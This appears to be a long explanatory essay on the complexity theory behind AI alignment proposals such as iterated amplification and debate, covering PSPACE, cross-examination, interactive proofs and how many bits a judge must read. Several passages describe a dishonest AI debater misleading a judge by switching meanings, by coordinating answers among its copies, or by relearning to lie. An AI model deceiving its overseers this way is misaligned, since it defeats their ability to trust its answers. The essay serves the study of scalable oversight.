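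Running the whole tree takes a huge number of calls. The computer doesn't keep the helpers' answers, so it has to work out each one twice per round, once to add it and once to subtract it. In this example it works out each answer eight times, so in a tree of depth ten it would consult every leaf 8¹⁰ times, or about a billion. The algorithm in *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (Asadi and Cleve, 2026) avoids much of this repetition by storing the answers from several levels down on top of other data. For a tree of depth log n with fan-out two and answers of log n bits, it runs in polynomial time with roughly (log n)¹⁺ᵋ bits of memory, compared with (log n)² for the depth-first method. ε can be as small as one likes, but the running time grows as it shrinks.

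Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, used the Cook–Mertz algorithm to prove that a computer can simulate any t-step run of a Turing machine with several tapes in about √(t log t) memory. The previous best bound, from the 1970s, was t/log t. For a trillion steps, the new bound is about 6 million cells and the old one about 25 billion, again ignoring constant factors.

The proof turns the run into a delegation tree by dividing the steps into blocks of length s and assigning an agent to each block. Each agent reports what the machine has written on the relevant stretch of tape by the end of its block, which requires asking about a small, fixed number of earlier blocks. The tree has a depth of about t/s, and each answer has about s bits. Running the tree depth first would take about (t/s) × s = t cells, which saves no memory. The Cook–Mertz algorithm needs about s + (t/s)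 × log s, which is smallest when the two terms are roughly equal, at s ≈ √(t log t). However, the agents ask about the same blocks repeatedly, so the tree's size is exponential in t/s.

Williams's theorem implies that some problems solvable with n cells of memory need almost n² steps. Reducing the memory needed for a t-step computation to tᵋ for every positive ε would prove that P ≠ PSPACE, and that trees of polynomial depth can do more than a single polynomial-time agent. In August 2026, √(t log t) was still the record for machines with several tapes, according to the problem tracker *Improve TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[sqrt(t log t)]*, and a claimed improvement to √t had been withdrawn because of an error. For machines with one tape, √t had been the best bound for decades, but *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a result from October that lowers it to t^(2/5).

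These results show that a deeper tree needs very little extra memory if every agent comes with a complete table of its answers, but people and AI models don't come with one. The algorithm also has to know how an agent would combine "answers" that no helper gave, such as the 2 and 3 in the first row above. It calculates this from the agent's responses to every possible combination of real answers. Two one-bit answers have four combinations, but ten answers of 10,000 bits each have 2¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

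Agents must also give the same answer every time, or the subtraction will not undo the addition. In *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)*, Ben Daniel (2026) notes that Williams's argument fails for machines that toss coins, because every repetition would have to use the same tosses. For those machines, a different method gives the weaker bound in the title. A tree of people or models therefore has to run depth first, with memory that grows in proportion to depth. That much memory is manageable when the number of calls already limits the depth to five, or even 38.

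### Waiting time

A computer can reuse memory but not time, as *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* (Computational Complexity, 2025) notes in its account of Williams's theorem. Extra agents can save time only on steps that do not depend on one another.

The *work* in a tree is the total time its agents spend. The waiting time cannot be shorter than the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. In the transit example, the work is 2 hours 45 minutes. The longest chain consists of the root, the agent asked about cost and one of that agent's helpers, so with enough people the answer takes 45 minutes, and adding more does not shorten it.

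The five-level tree with fan-out ten takes 27,778 hours of work, but it can finish in as little as 90 minutes, the time for a chain of six agents, if each agent that delegates asks all ten questions at once. If each question depends on the answer to the previous one, no two agents work at the same time, and the root waits more than three years, even if work continues day and night. Christiano and colleagues point out that copies of a model can work one after another, so a task that is hard to share among human colleagues may still suit amplification. That is true of the quality of the answer, but it does not shorten the wait.

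In 1993 the economist Roy Radner modelled an organisation as a group of managers who add numbers. In one unit of time, a manager can read one number and add it to a running total. The number may come from outside the organisation or be another manager's total, which takes no time to send.

Suppose the managers have to add 40 numbers. One manager takes 40 units. Eight managers can add five numbers each in five units, and if one of them then reads the other seven totals, they finish after 12. Combining the totals in pairs is quicker, leaving four totals after six units, two after seven and one after eight. Sixteen managers can finish in seven units, but no number of managers can finish in six. A total can include only one number after the first unit, and that count can at most double in each later unit, so it covers at most 32 numbers after six units.

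In this model a large fan-out reduces the number of levels but slows the manager at the top, who has to read every report. Delegation also adds work. The eight managers make 47 additions instead of 40, because they read seven totals as well as the original numbers.

Addition is easy to share because any grouping of the numbers gives the same total. Other tasks need a change of method. Suppose a table sends each of 64 numbers to another, and we want to know where one number ends up after 32 moves. One agent can look up the 32 moves in a row. Alternatively, 64 agents can each find where a different number goes after two moves, then use one another's results to work out four moves, and so on. They finish in five rounds but make 320 lookups.

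For some problems in P, nobody knows a shortcut like this. One such problem is finding the output of a circuit in which each logic gate may depend on the outputs of earlier gates. If polynomially many agents could always solve this problem in a time that grew only as a power of log n, they could solve every problem in P that quickly. Most researchers believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

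Even with no limit on the number of agents, the best general method known speeds up a computation by only a logarithmic factor. Patrick Dymond and Martin Tompa showed in 1985 that an alternating Turing machine can reproduce a t-step run in time t/log t, and Williams lists a faster method as an open question. Since alternating time corresponds to the depth of a tree, a run of a trillion steps would finish about 40 times faster, using a tree that may have exponentially many agents.

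### Training a model to replace the tree

Iterated amplification runs only one level of the tree at a time. It trains a model M to imitate the human working with M's help, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls Amp(M). If M starts by giving the human's unaided answers and each round of imitation is perfect, then after k rounds M gives the same answers as a tree of depth k.

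Suppose the fan-out is ten and each round needs 10,000 example questions. Each example takes ten calls to the model and one to the human, or to a model that imitates the human, so six rounds take 660,000 calls. The full six-level tree takes 1,111,110 calls to answer one question. After training, the model answers each question in a single call. The number of training calls grows in proportion to depth instead of exponentially, if the model can learn to do what the tree does and deeper levels don't need many more examples.

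The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues were an early test of this idea, with small neural networks and a fixed program in place of the human:

| Task | Question | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does a number end up after k moves? | Make half the moves, then the other half from there | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, if x is defined from y and z? | Find y and z, then look up the result | 6,000 |
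| Wildcard search | What do all the entries that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\* add up to? | Replace the first \* by 0, then by 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Union find | What is the label of the group that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first stop on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

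The model received a set of facts, such as a permutation or a map, and questions about them, but not the correct answers. Only the replies to the program's simplest questions, such as where a single move leads, were guaranteed to be correct. The tasks grew from size 8 to size 64, increasing each time the model correctly predicted at least 85% of the team's answers.

Amplification learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained directly on correct answers. It used about twice as much computation per question. Producing one training answer took between three and ten calls to both the model and a second one that imitated the program, but the researchers spread this computation out by training on each answer about ten times. They also let the model process each set of facts once and reuse the result for many questions, which made training about ten times faster.

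In the shortest-path task, the program looked for the first stop on the way from x to y by querying the model with that same question. It then either repeated the query or picked a random neighbour of x, and kept whichever stop seemed closer. A tree of agents delegating this way would never end. The program worked in training because the answers came from the current model, whose outputs began as guesses and gradually improved.

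The training questions also had to include every kind of subquestion that the program might generate. This was easy in the experiments, because the subquestions were the same kinds as the original questions. For a real problem such as the transit design, somebody would have to construct a suitable set of questions.

Running the program's decompositions directly as a recursive algorithm would have been inefficient for all five tasks. But each task can also be solved by an ordinary efficient program, so the model had a shortcut to learn. The experiments therefore couldn't show what happens when a tree has no shortcut.

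### The objection about physical machines

If a polynomial-time procedure could train and run a model that always gave the same answers as a tree of polynomial depth, it could solve every problem in PSPACE. For this reason, a commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objected that nobody can build the optimal models that the safety arguments describe, while acknowledging that this assumes P does not contain PSPACE. The commenter also pointed out a tension in Hubinger's proofs, which let the human consult the model within polynomial time even though a real model could not answer such hard questions that quickly.

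One reply treated P as an analogy for the problems that humans can solve. On that reading, the premise that no physical machine can solve problems outside P becomes the much less plausible claim that no machine can solve problems that humans can't. The objector answered that the post used P literally, but was willing to believe that AI offers at most a polynomial speed-up over humans.

Another commenter observed that ordinary computers can solve problems outside P, although the time becomes impractical as the problems grow. The objector had meant "in practice", but the difference matters because a computer that can make a trillion calls can give the optimal answer for every formula with up to 38 variables. At a billion calls per second, a formula with 100 variables would take about 80 trillion years this way. The objection therefore applies to questions above a certain size, which depends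 on the total budget and on whether the model has found a shortcut.

Another comment gave the example of an AI that devises a new algorithm to estimate the efficiency of a wind turbine. The task may always have been in P, and humans may just not have written the program yet. In such cases a model can be far more useful than an unaided person without solving anything outside P, so the objection does not apply.

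Hubinger agreed that arguments about optimal models do not automatically apply to real ones, but did not see this as necessarily a problem for the proposals. In Hubinger's view, it means researchers need to find guarantees that hold for models that are not optimal. The proofs for amplification work by induction and assume at every level that the helpers' answers are exactly right.

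## Debate between unbounded agents

Running a whole tree can take exponentially many calls. In a debate, an opponent chooses which branch to follow, so the judge sees only one path from the root to a leaf.

### One path through the tree

Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 prime numbers below 64. The true number is 18. A delegation tree could find it by halving the range until each agent at the bottom had one number to test, which would take 127 agents. Irving and colleagues describe a debate that exposes the false claim with a single test. Alice states how many primes each half of the range contains, and the two counts must add up to the total. Bob picks a count that is wrong, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one number is left:

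| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Count for the first half | Count for the second half | Half that Bob attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 63 | 19 | 11 | 8 | Second |
| 32 to 63 | 8 | 4 | 4 | Second |
| 48 to 63 | 4 | 2 | 2 | First |
| 48 to 55 | 2 | 1 | 1 | First |
| 48 to 51 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Second |
| 50 to 51 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Second |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 51 is prime. The judge finds that 51 = 3 × 17, so Bob wins. The judge has checked six additions and tested one number.

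Two true counts can't add up to a false total, so whenever Alice's total is false, at least one of her two counts is also false, and Bob can challenge it. If Alice had started with 18 and given true counts throughout, Bob would have had no winning choice. Alice's best strategy is therefore to tell the truth from the start. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the debate takes 100 rounds, while the tree would need more than 10³⁰ agents at the bottom.

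The same game can settle a dispute about a long computation. Alice states the contents of a machine's tape at the halfway point and at the end, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. After k rounds, a dispute about 2ᵏ steps narrows to one step, which the judge checks. This works only if each step has a single correct outcome. If the steps involve chance, Alice can choose outcomes that are each plausible but together lead to a very unlikely result, and Bob can't point to any one step as wrong. Fixing the random numbers in advance solves this in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real agents could learn to play the resulting game.

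Because the debate follows only one path, the judge must let Bob win by refuting one of Alice's counts, even if he ignores most of the others. In competitive debating, by contrast, speakers lose marks for leaving arguments unanswered. The method would be useless if the judge still favoured Alice because her other counts were right. Debaters also can't change their answers. If Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday, Bob suggests Bali and Alice then switches to Hawaii, Bob should win because Alice has given up on Alaska.

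### Why debate reaches PSPACE

In the formal version, Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". They take turns writing messages, and the number and length of the messages are polynomial in the length of the question. The judge is a polynomial-time algorithm that reads the question and the transcript and names the winner. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* defines the debate as solving a problem if Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is "yes".

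The formula ∃x ∀y ∃z [(x or y) and (z ≠ y)], which took a tree of 15 agents to evaluate, takes a debate three moves. Alice sets the variables marked ∃ ("there is") and Bob sets those marked ∀ ("for every"), in the order in which they appear:

1. Alice sets x to true.
2. Bob sets y to true.
3. Alice sets z to false.

The judge fills in these values and finds that both parts of the formula hold, so Alice wins. If Bob had set y to false, Alice would have set z to true and still won. But Alice could have lost, even though the formula is true, if she had first set x to false. Bob could then have set y to false, making "x or y" false whatever Alice did next.

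The order of the variables matters. In ∃x ∃z ∀y [(x or y) and (z ≠ y)], Alice has to set z before Bob sets y. Bob then wins by giving y the same value as z, so this formula is false.

We can prove that the method always works by reasoning backwards from the end of the game. Call a position good if the formula is true once the values chosen so far are filled in. When no variables are left, the judge can check whether the position is good, and Alice wins exactly when it is. If it is Alice's turn in a good position, at least one value leads to another good position, by the meaning of "there is". If it is Bob's turn, both values do, by the meaning of "for every". Alice can therefore keep the position good until the end. If the position is bad, every value Alice can choose leads to another bad position, and at least one of Bob's values does too, so Bob can keep it bad until the end. Under optimal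 play, Alice therefore wins exactly when the formula is true.

Since a polynomial-time program can translate any PSPACE problem into such a formula, debate solves every problem in PSPACE. It can't solve problems outside PSPACE, for the same reason that trees of polynomial depth can't. Drucker credits the theorem to Ashok Chandra and Larry Stockmeyer (1976), and it is the same result as the one for polynomial-time alternating Turing machines. The judge in this proof reads the whole transcript, but *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that reading about log n bits can be enough.

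With debate, evaluating a formula with 100 variables takes 100 moves instead of 2.5 × 10³⁰ agents. This reduces what the judge has to see, but Alice may still have to work through the whole tree to choose the right first move.

### Rounds as a depth budget

A debater can set many variables in one move, so the length of a debate depends on how often the debaters alternate. Stockmeyer and Celia Wrathall showed in 1976 that debates with a fixed number n of moves reach the n-th level of the polynomial hierarchy. Debates reach PSPACE if the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question.

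For example, Alice might propose a bus timetable, and Bob might then choose k roads to close. The judge checks whether the buses still run on time. This debate has two moves and belongs to the second level. If the bus company may plan detours after the closures, the debate needs a third move, in which Alice chooses the detours, and the question belongs to the third level.

A delegation tree of constant depth can solve only problems in P. A debate of constant length can solve problems outside P, unless P equals NP, because each move selects one of exponentially many possible statements. A debater who may write 1,000 bits, for example, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ options. The tree of possible debates therefore has an enormous fan-out, but the judge reads only one path through it.

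Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who can compare only two holiday destinations at a time. Alice names a destination, Bob names a better one if it exists, and the judge compares the two, so one comparison is enough however many destinations there are. A delegation tree in which each agent compares the winners from two helpers needs a depth of 20 for a million destinations. Amplification avoids this disadvantage if the agent that chooses the subquestions learns to look for mistakes in the answers, as Bob does.

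Nobody has proved that extra rounds always help. If two neighbouring levels of the hierarchy are equal, all higher levels are equal to them too. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) surveys earlier results showing that when the judge can consult an oracle, whether extra rounds help depends on the oracle. Johan Håstad constructed an oracle for which every extra round lets debates solve more problems. For each k, Ker-I Ko constructed an oracle for which k rounds solve more problems than fewer rounds do, but adding any fixed number of further rounds doesn't help. If human judgment is the oracle, we can't tell from the theory how many rounds are worth having.

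A practical debate also needs a rule for questions that can't be settled within its limit. Suppose the limit is 100 moves and Alice says the question would take longer. Irving and colleagues suggest testing this by playing on, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, Alice was wrong. Otherwise, the judge accepts that the debate can't settle the question. A question can be settled within the limit even if some possible lines of play are much longer. Professional games of Go, for example, rarely last more than 400 moves, although researchers have constructed artificial ones of more than 10⁴⁷.

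The judge must not accept pleas of ignorance too easily, or debaters could avoid every difficult question. Researchers can measure how often debaters admit ignorance, but may not notice when debaters should have admitted it and didn't.

### Optimal play, unlimited debaters and a reliable judge

The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge makes no errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues aimed to remove the assumption of unlimited computing power.

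Optimal play matters because the judge sees only one line of the game. Alice's victory shows that Bob's replies failed, but it doesn't rule out a better reply that Bob missed. If the judge can't rely on optimal play, debate can only decide problems in NP, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge. The judge can then trust an answer only if the transcript contains a proof that the judge could have checked without an opponent.

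Real debaters will fall somewhere in between. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to optimal play will sometimes miss arguments but won't deliberately mislead the judge. They call this hope "far from a solid argument" and expect the outcome to depend heavily on the judge and the judge's instructions. Training might also cycle. Once both debaters are honest, they no longer need to detect lies and may forget how, which would let one of them win by lying again.

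*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes the need for a reliable judge as a need for "good human input", meaning that people reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. Irving and colleagues warn about belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what they already believe. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

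However, a judge may not need to understand the subject. Suppose the debate is about a proof thousands of pages long, and Alice has to name the first line that contains a mistake. In naming it, she accepts all the earlier lines, so Bob can use them to defend the disputed line, and the judge only has to decide whether it follows from them. People can sometimes do this without knowing what the terms mean, but Irving and colleagues leave open whether people can do it reliably.

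### Cross-examination

The halving game for a long computation fails if the tape is too long to write down, because Alice can then give only a vague description of the tape at the halfway point. If Bob attacks the first half, she can interpret the description as the tape that the first half really produces. If he attacks the second half, she can interpret it as a tape that would lead to her false result. She can therefore defend whichever half Bob attacks, although no single interpretation makes both halves correct.

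*Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on research at OpenAI in late 2019, describes the same problem in debates between people about physics. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the tub need not overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, the amount of displaced water doesn't increase. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked, and the judge had too little text to notice the switch.

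The solution was *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent made just after the opponent wrote the disputed statement. The copy hasn't seen the later moves, so it can't choose a meaning to suit them. If it says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If it says the term includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. If its answers vary, the honest debater can ask several times and show the judge a contradiction.

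In an early experiment by Irving and colleagues, a neural network had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, which an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing. The honest debater won 88.9% of games when the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar could adapt the lie during the game.

In theory, cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. The tiling problem shows why. Alice claims that certain types of tile can cover an N-by-N floor so that all touching edges match, where N has 31 digits. The floor has at least 10⁶⁰ squares, so Alice can't write down a plan. The debate goes as follows:

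1. Bob names two neighbouring squares.
2. The judge asks one copy of Alice which tile lies on the first square, and another copy which tile lies on the second.
3. Alice wins if the two edges match, and Bob wins if they don't.

In an ordinary debate, Alice would hear about both squares and could invent two tiles that match. Here, each copy hears about only one square, so its answer can't depend on the other copy's answer. The answers the copies would give for all the squares therefore form one fixed plan, though nobody writes it down. If a valid plan exists, Alice can answer from it and always win. If none exists, every plan contains a mismatch, and Bob, who can predict the copies' answers, names the two squares where it occurs. A polynomial-time program can translate every problem in NEXP into a tiling problem of this kind, so debate with cross-examination can solve them all.

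Because NEXP contains EXP, debate with cross-examination is provably more powerful than an unaided judge. Nobody has proved this for ordinary debate, or that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, so cross-examination might add nothing to ordinary debate.

It is also unclear whether optimal play exists. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game has no equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater could do better by changing only their own. Without one, training might never converge. A dishonest debater wants to give answers that all its own copies agree on but its opponent can't predict. This is impossible if both debaters are copies of the same model, because the opponent knows everything the copies know. Barnes and colleagues compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates have to make the same move but can't agree on it in secret.

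The rules may also matter more in cross-examination than in ordinary debate. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveyed many variants of games in which both players see every move, and all of them reach exactly PSPACE. No complexity class was known to correspond as reliably to games in which players lack some of the information, as the copies do in cross-examination.

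### Pointers

Cross-examination commits a debater to an exponentially large plan. With pointers, the plan can be of any size, and debate reaches RE.

Suppose Alice claims that a program eventually stops. She commits to a table with one row for each step and one column for each cell of the program's tape, ending in a row where the program has stopped. Bob places a pointer on an entry that doesn't follow from the row above. The judge moves the pointer to the neighbouring entries, opens them and checks them against the program's rule. Alice can provide a table with no mistakes if and only if the program stops.

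The judge needs pointers because the row number may have too many digits for the judge to read. The judge also needs a trustworthy way to move a pointer by one place, to be sure that two entries are neighbours. The judge's own work depends only on the length of the question, whereas a delegation tree with pointers may run forever if the program never stops.

The debaters' work has no such limit. Alice has to run the program to the end, and Bob has to check the whole table. Real computers have finite memory, so the result has little practical meaning, but it shows that debate can solve any problem in RE even when the judge's time is limited.

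### A single untrusted agent

Complexity theorists also found a way to reach PSPACE without an opponent. In an *interactive proof*, a judge asks one untrusted agent questions that depend on coin tosses. Suppose the agent claims that two bus networks differ in more than the names of their stops. The judge secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, renames its stops at random, shows the agent the result and asks which network it came from. If the agent's claim is true, an agent with unlimited computing power can always tell. If the claim is false, the agent can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

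In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, a theorem known as IP = PSPACE. His proof builds on a method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan that turns formulas into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes x × y, and "x or y" becomes x + y − x × y. The judge can then substitute numbers other than 0 and 1 for the variables.

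Suppose the agent claims that all four combinations of x and y make "x or y" true, when only three do. The judge does arithmetic modulo 101 and asks how many values of y work for a given x. The true answer is x + 1, which is 1 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1. To support its false total of four, the agent might say that the answer is always 2. The judge sets x to a random number, say 7, and adds the formula's values for y = 0 and y = 1. These are 7 and 1, which add up to 8 instead of 2, so the judge catches the lie. The agent would have escaped only if the judge had picked 1, a one in 101 chance.

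When there are more variables, the judge replaces them with random numbers one at a time, and the agent makes a new claim after each replacement. The judge evaluates the formula only once, at the end. PSPACE problems need extra steps to keep the polynomials simple.

Random choices work badly in the original debate about primes. If Bob had tossed a coin each time, the chance of finding the false count in all six rounds would have been one in 64, and with 100 rounds it would be one in 2¹⁰⁰. With arithmetic, a false answer differs from the true one at nearly all the numbers the judge might pick, so random questions can replace a skilled opponent. The judge also no longer has to assume optimal play, because if the claim is false, no strategy gives the agent more than a small chance of success.

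Theorists have extended this approach to two agents that may work together but can't communicate during questioning. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that such pairs reach NEXP, a theorem known as MIP = NEXP. In 2020, Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved that the pair can reach RE if they share entangled quantum particles, which produce correlated measurements even when the agents are apart. This result is known as MIP\* = RE.

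### Why these proofs fail with human judges

Suppose the formula contains a question for a person, such as whether a contract is fair with clause x, clause y, both or neither. The person can answer in all four cases, but a contract in which x is 7 is meaningless. The judge could calculate a value for x = 7 from the four answers. With 100 optional clauses, however, the judge would need 2¹⁰⁰ answers. The same problem prevents the Cook–Mertz algorithm from running a tree of people.

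The debate proof avoids the problem because the debaters set every variable to true or false, so the judge asks the person only about real contracts. This means that the debate theorem relativises, unlike IP = PSPACE.

Chang and colleagues proved that the failure is typical. For an oracle chosen at random, a single untrusted agent falls short of PSPACE with probability one. Their proof uses the question of whether the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of the strings of length n. For n = 50 there are about 10¹⁵ strings, so there is at least one that a judge limited to a million queries has at most about a one-in-a-billion chance of checking. Changing the oracle's answer for that string changes whether the count is odd or even, but hardly affects how often the agent can convince the judge. The judge must therefore be unreliable in at least one of the two cases. The proof extends to several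 agents who can't communicate.

Two debaters can settle this question with the method from the primes example. In each round, Alice says whether each half of the remaining strings contains an odd or an even number of "yes" answers, and Bob picks a half where he disputes her claim. After 50 rounds they disagree about one string, and the judge asks the oracle about it. *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) shows more generally that debate equals PSPACE for every oracle, as long as the judge may read the whole transcript and the PSPACE computer's questions to the oracle count towards its memory.

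A single agent can still reach PSPACE with an oracle in two ways, but neither helps much when the oracle is human judgment. Chang and colleagues showed that a single agent can do so with any oracle if the judge only has to be right more than half the time, but the margin above one half may be exponentially small. Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, proved that IP = PSPACE also holds for oracles that can answer the arithmetical versions of their questions as well as the originals, which human judgment can't do.

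The following table compares what each class requires:

| Class | If the judge is an ordinary algorithm | If the judge also consults an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One untrusted agent | Two competing debaters |
| NEXP | Two agents who may collude but can't communicate | Two competing debaters with cross-examination |
| RE | Two such agents who share entangled particles | Two competing debaters with pointers to a table of any size |

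The methods in the last column assume more about how the agents behave. A debate protects the judge only if the debaters compete and the honest one plays well enough to expose a lie, whereas an interactive proof does so against any strategy, including collusion.

The requirement that results relativise is a heuristic. Nobody has defined precisely which results count as non-relativising, and someone may still find a way to use one with human judges. If a program with known code can judge the debate, as in checking a formal proof, the methods in the middle column are also available. A result that relativises may still be impractical, because these theorems use an oracle to represent the limits of human judgment but place no computational limits on the debaters.

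## How much of a debate the judge must read

In the proof that debate reaches PSPACE, the judge reads the whole transcript. If the judge is a person, this may be the most time-consuming part of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* keeps the debaters' computing power unlimited and examines how few bits the judge can read and still always name the right winner.

Let f be the function that gives the correct answer to each n-bit question, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Both debaters see the question and take turns writing one bit at a time. The judge then reads single bits of the question or the transcript, and can use the bits read so far to choose the next one. In this section, each bit read from either source is one judge query. The *debate query complexity* of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest number of queries that lets the judge always decide correctly, provided that the debater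 with the right answer plays well. The definition does not limit the length of the debate.

The two basic upper bounds depend on a circuit that computes f. A circuit is a network of logic gates, each of which computes one bit from two others. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from the question to the output. All logarithms below are base 2.

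### Following one path through a circuit

Suppose a passenger can reach the airport if stations a and b are both open, or if c and d are. The circuit for "(a and b) or (c and d)" has three gates and depth two. Only b is closed, and Alice argues for "yes".

The debate starts at the "or" gate. An "or" is true if any of its inputs is true, so Alice points to the input she says is true, "c and d". An "and" is false if any of its inputs is false, so Bob has to point to a station he says is closed. Whether he picks c or d, the judge finds it open, and Alice wins. The judge has read one bit from Alice, one from Bob and one from the question.

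For any circuit of "and" and "or" gates that computes f, the judge reads one bit per level to follow the path, then one bit of the question, so DQC(f) is at most the circuit's depth plus one. The method adapts a game that Karchmer and Wigderson used to relate circuit depth to the number of bits two people must exchange.

This works well for shallow circuits. But if a circuit has a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge may have to read 1,001 bits.

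### Writing out every gate

The second method avoids this dependence on depth. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob challenges one gate. The judge reads the gate's number, Alice's value for it and the values of its two inputs. Bob wins if Alice's value does not follow from those inputs. He also wins if he challenges the output gate and Alice has given it the value 0, because her own list then supports "no". Otherwise, Alice wins.

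If every value in the list follows from its inputs, the list is the correct computation. So when the right answer is "no", any list Alice ends with a 1 must contain a mistake, and Bob can name the gate where it occurs. When the right answer is "yes", she can write a correct list, and Bob has no mistake to name.

For example, suppose the question is whether an odd number of 1,048,576 bits are 1. A circuit can combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one remains, using 1,048,575 gates. Bob needs 20 bits to name a gate, so the judge reads at most 20 + 3 = 23 bits. In general, DQC(f) is at most log(size) + 3, so doubling the size of the circuit adds only one query. For the circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the number of queries falls from 1,001 to 23.

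*Debate is efficient with your time* calls this method cross-examination, although it uses no copies of a debater. Alice commits herself to the whole computation by writing it down before Bob chooses what to challenge.

### Simulating the judge

Some problems in PSPACE may need exponentially large circuits, and the logarithm of an exponential size is still a polynomial number of queries. The main theorem gets around this by applying the second method to the judge's computation instead of to f:

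1. Alice and Bob hold an ordinary debate of polynomial length.
2. An ordinary judge would now run a polynomial-time algorithm on the question and the transcript. A circuit with polynomially many gates can do the same work. Alice writes down the value of every gate in this circuit, to show that the ordinary judge would rule for her.
3. Bob names a gate that he says is wrong.
4. The actual judge checks that gate.

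Alice can write a correct list if she won the ordinary debate, but if she lost it, any list that ends in her favour contains a mistake. The simulation therefore never changes the winner. The judge reads at most log m + 3 bits, where m is the number of gates in the ordinary judge's circuit. If m is n³, a question of 1,000 bits needs a billion gates, but the judge reads at most 33 bits. Since m is polynomial in n, log m is at most a constant times log n, written O(log n).

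Repeating the trick doesn't reduce the number of queries further. The new judge may have to look at any of the billion gates, so its circuit is about as large as the old judge's, and simulating it would add a few queries.

### Exactly which functions need O(log n) queries

The theorem states that the functions with a debate query complexity of O(log n) are exactly those in *PSPACE/poly*. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and an *advice string* of polynomial length. The advice can depend only on the length of the question, so all 1,000-bit questions share the same advice.

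The "/poly" is necessary because debate query complexity treats each input length n separately. A good judge must exist for every n, but there need not be a method for finding it. The class therefore includes some undecidable problems. One example is the problem of deciding, given a string of n ones, whether the n-th computer program ever stops. One bit of advice for each n is enough to solve it, although no program can compute all these bits.

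We have seen that O(log n) queries are enough for PSPACE, and the same argument works with advice. For the converse, suppose a judge reads at most a × log n bits, for some constant a. A table can describe everything this judge might do, including which bit it reads first and which it reads next after a 0 or a 1. The table has only about nᵃ entries, so it can serve as the advice.

The debate must also have polynomial length. The judge can only read the positions in the table, so we can delete every round in which the judge would never read either bit. This doesn't change which debater can win, even though a debater's later moves may depend on an earlier bit that the judge ignores. The debater with the right answer has a strategy that works against every possible reply, so that debater can imagine any reply in the deleted round and continue as if the opponent had made it. The result is an ordinary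 polynomial-length debate with a polynomial-time judge and advice, which can solve only problems in PSPACE/poly.

### The minimum number of queries

A judge's first query has one possible position. Its second has two, depending on the bit it read first, its third has four, and so on, so ℓ queries have 2^ℓ − 1 possible positions in total. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, all n bits must be among these positions, because changing a bit that the judge would never read can't change the winner. The judge therefore needs more than log n queries. In the example with 1,048,576 bits, it needs at least 21 queries, and the debate above uses at most 23.

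*Debate is efficient with your time* shows that a judge can decide a question of a million bits with very few queries. The number that the proof guarantees depends on the ordinary judge's circuit, and is 63 if the circuit has n³ gates, where n is the length of the question in bits. The paper concludes that only around 20 queries are needed, however complex the problem, but 20 is the minimum for functions that depend on every bit.

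Letting the judge toss coins hardly reduces the number of queries needed. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, a judge who is wrong at most a third of the time needs at least log n − 3 queries, or 17 for a million bits. For each bit, the proof takes two questions that differ only in that bit and have opposite answers. It then builds one transcript that could occur in a debate on either question, by having each debater play as they would on the question where they are right. A judge who doesn't read that bit can't tell which question is being debated, and must be wrong on one of the two. With fewer than log n − 3 queries, this happens for at least seven eighths of the pairs, so the judge is wrong at least 7/16 of the time.

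Conversely, we can replace a judge who tosses coins with one who doesn't. The replacement takes a majority vote among many fixed judges, and the debaters simulate the vote. This adds at most log(t + n) + 10 queries, where t is the length of the transcript and n is the length of the question. If the question and transcript together have a million bits, this adds at most 30 queries.

### Consequences for circuits

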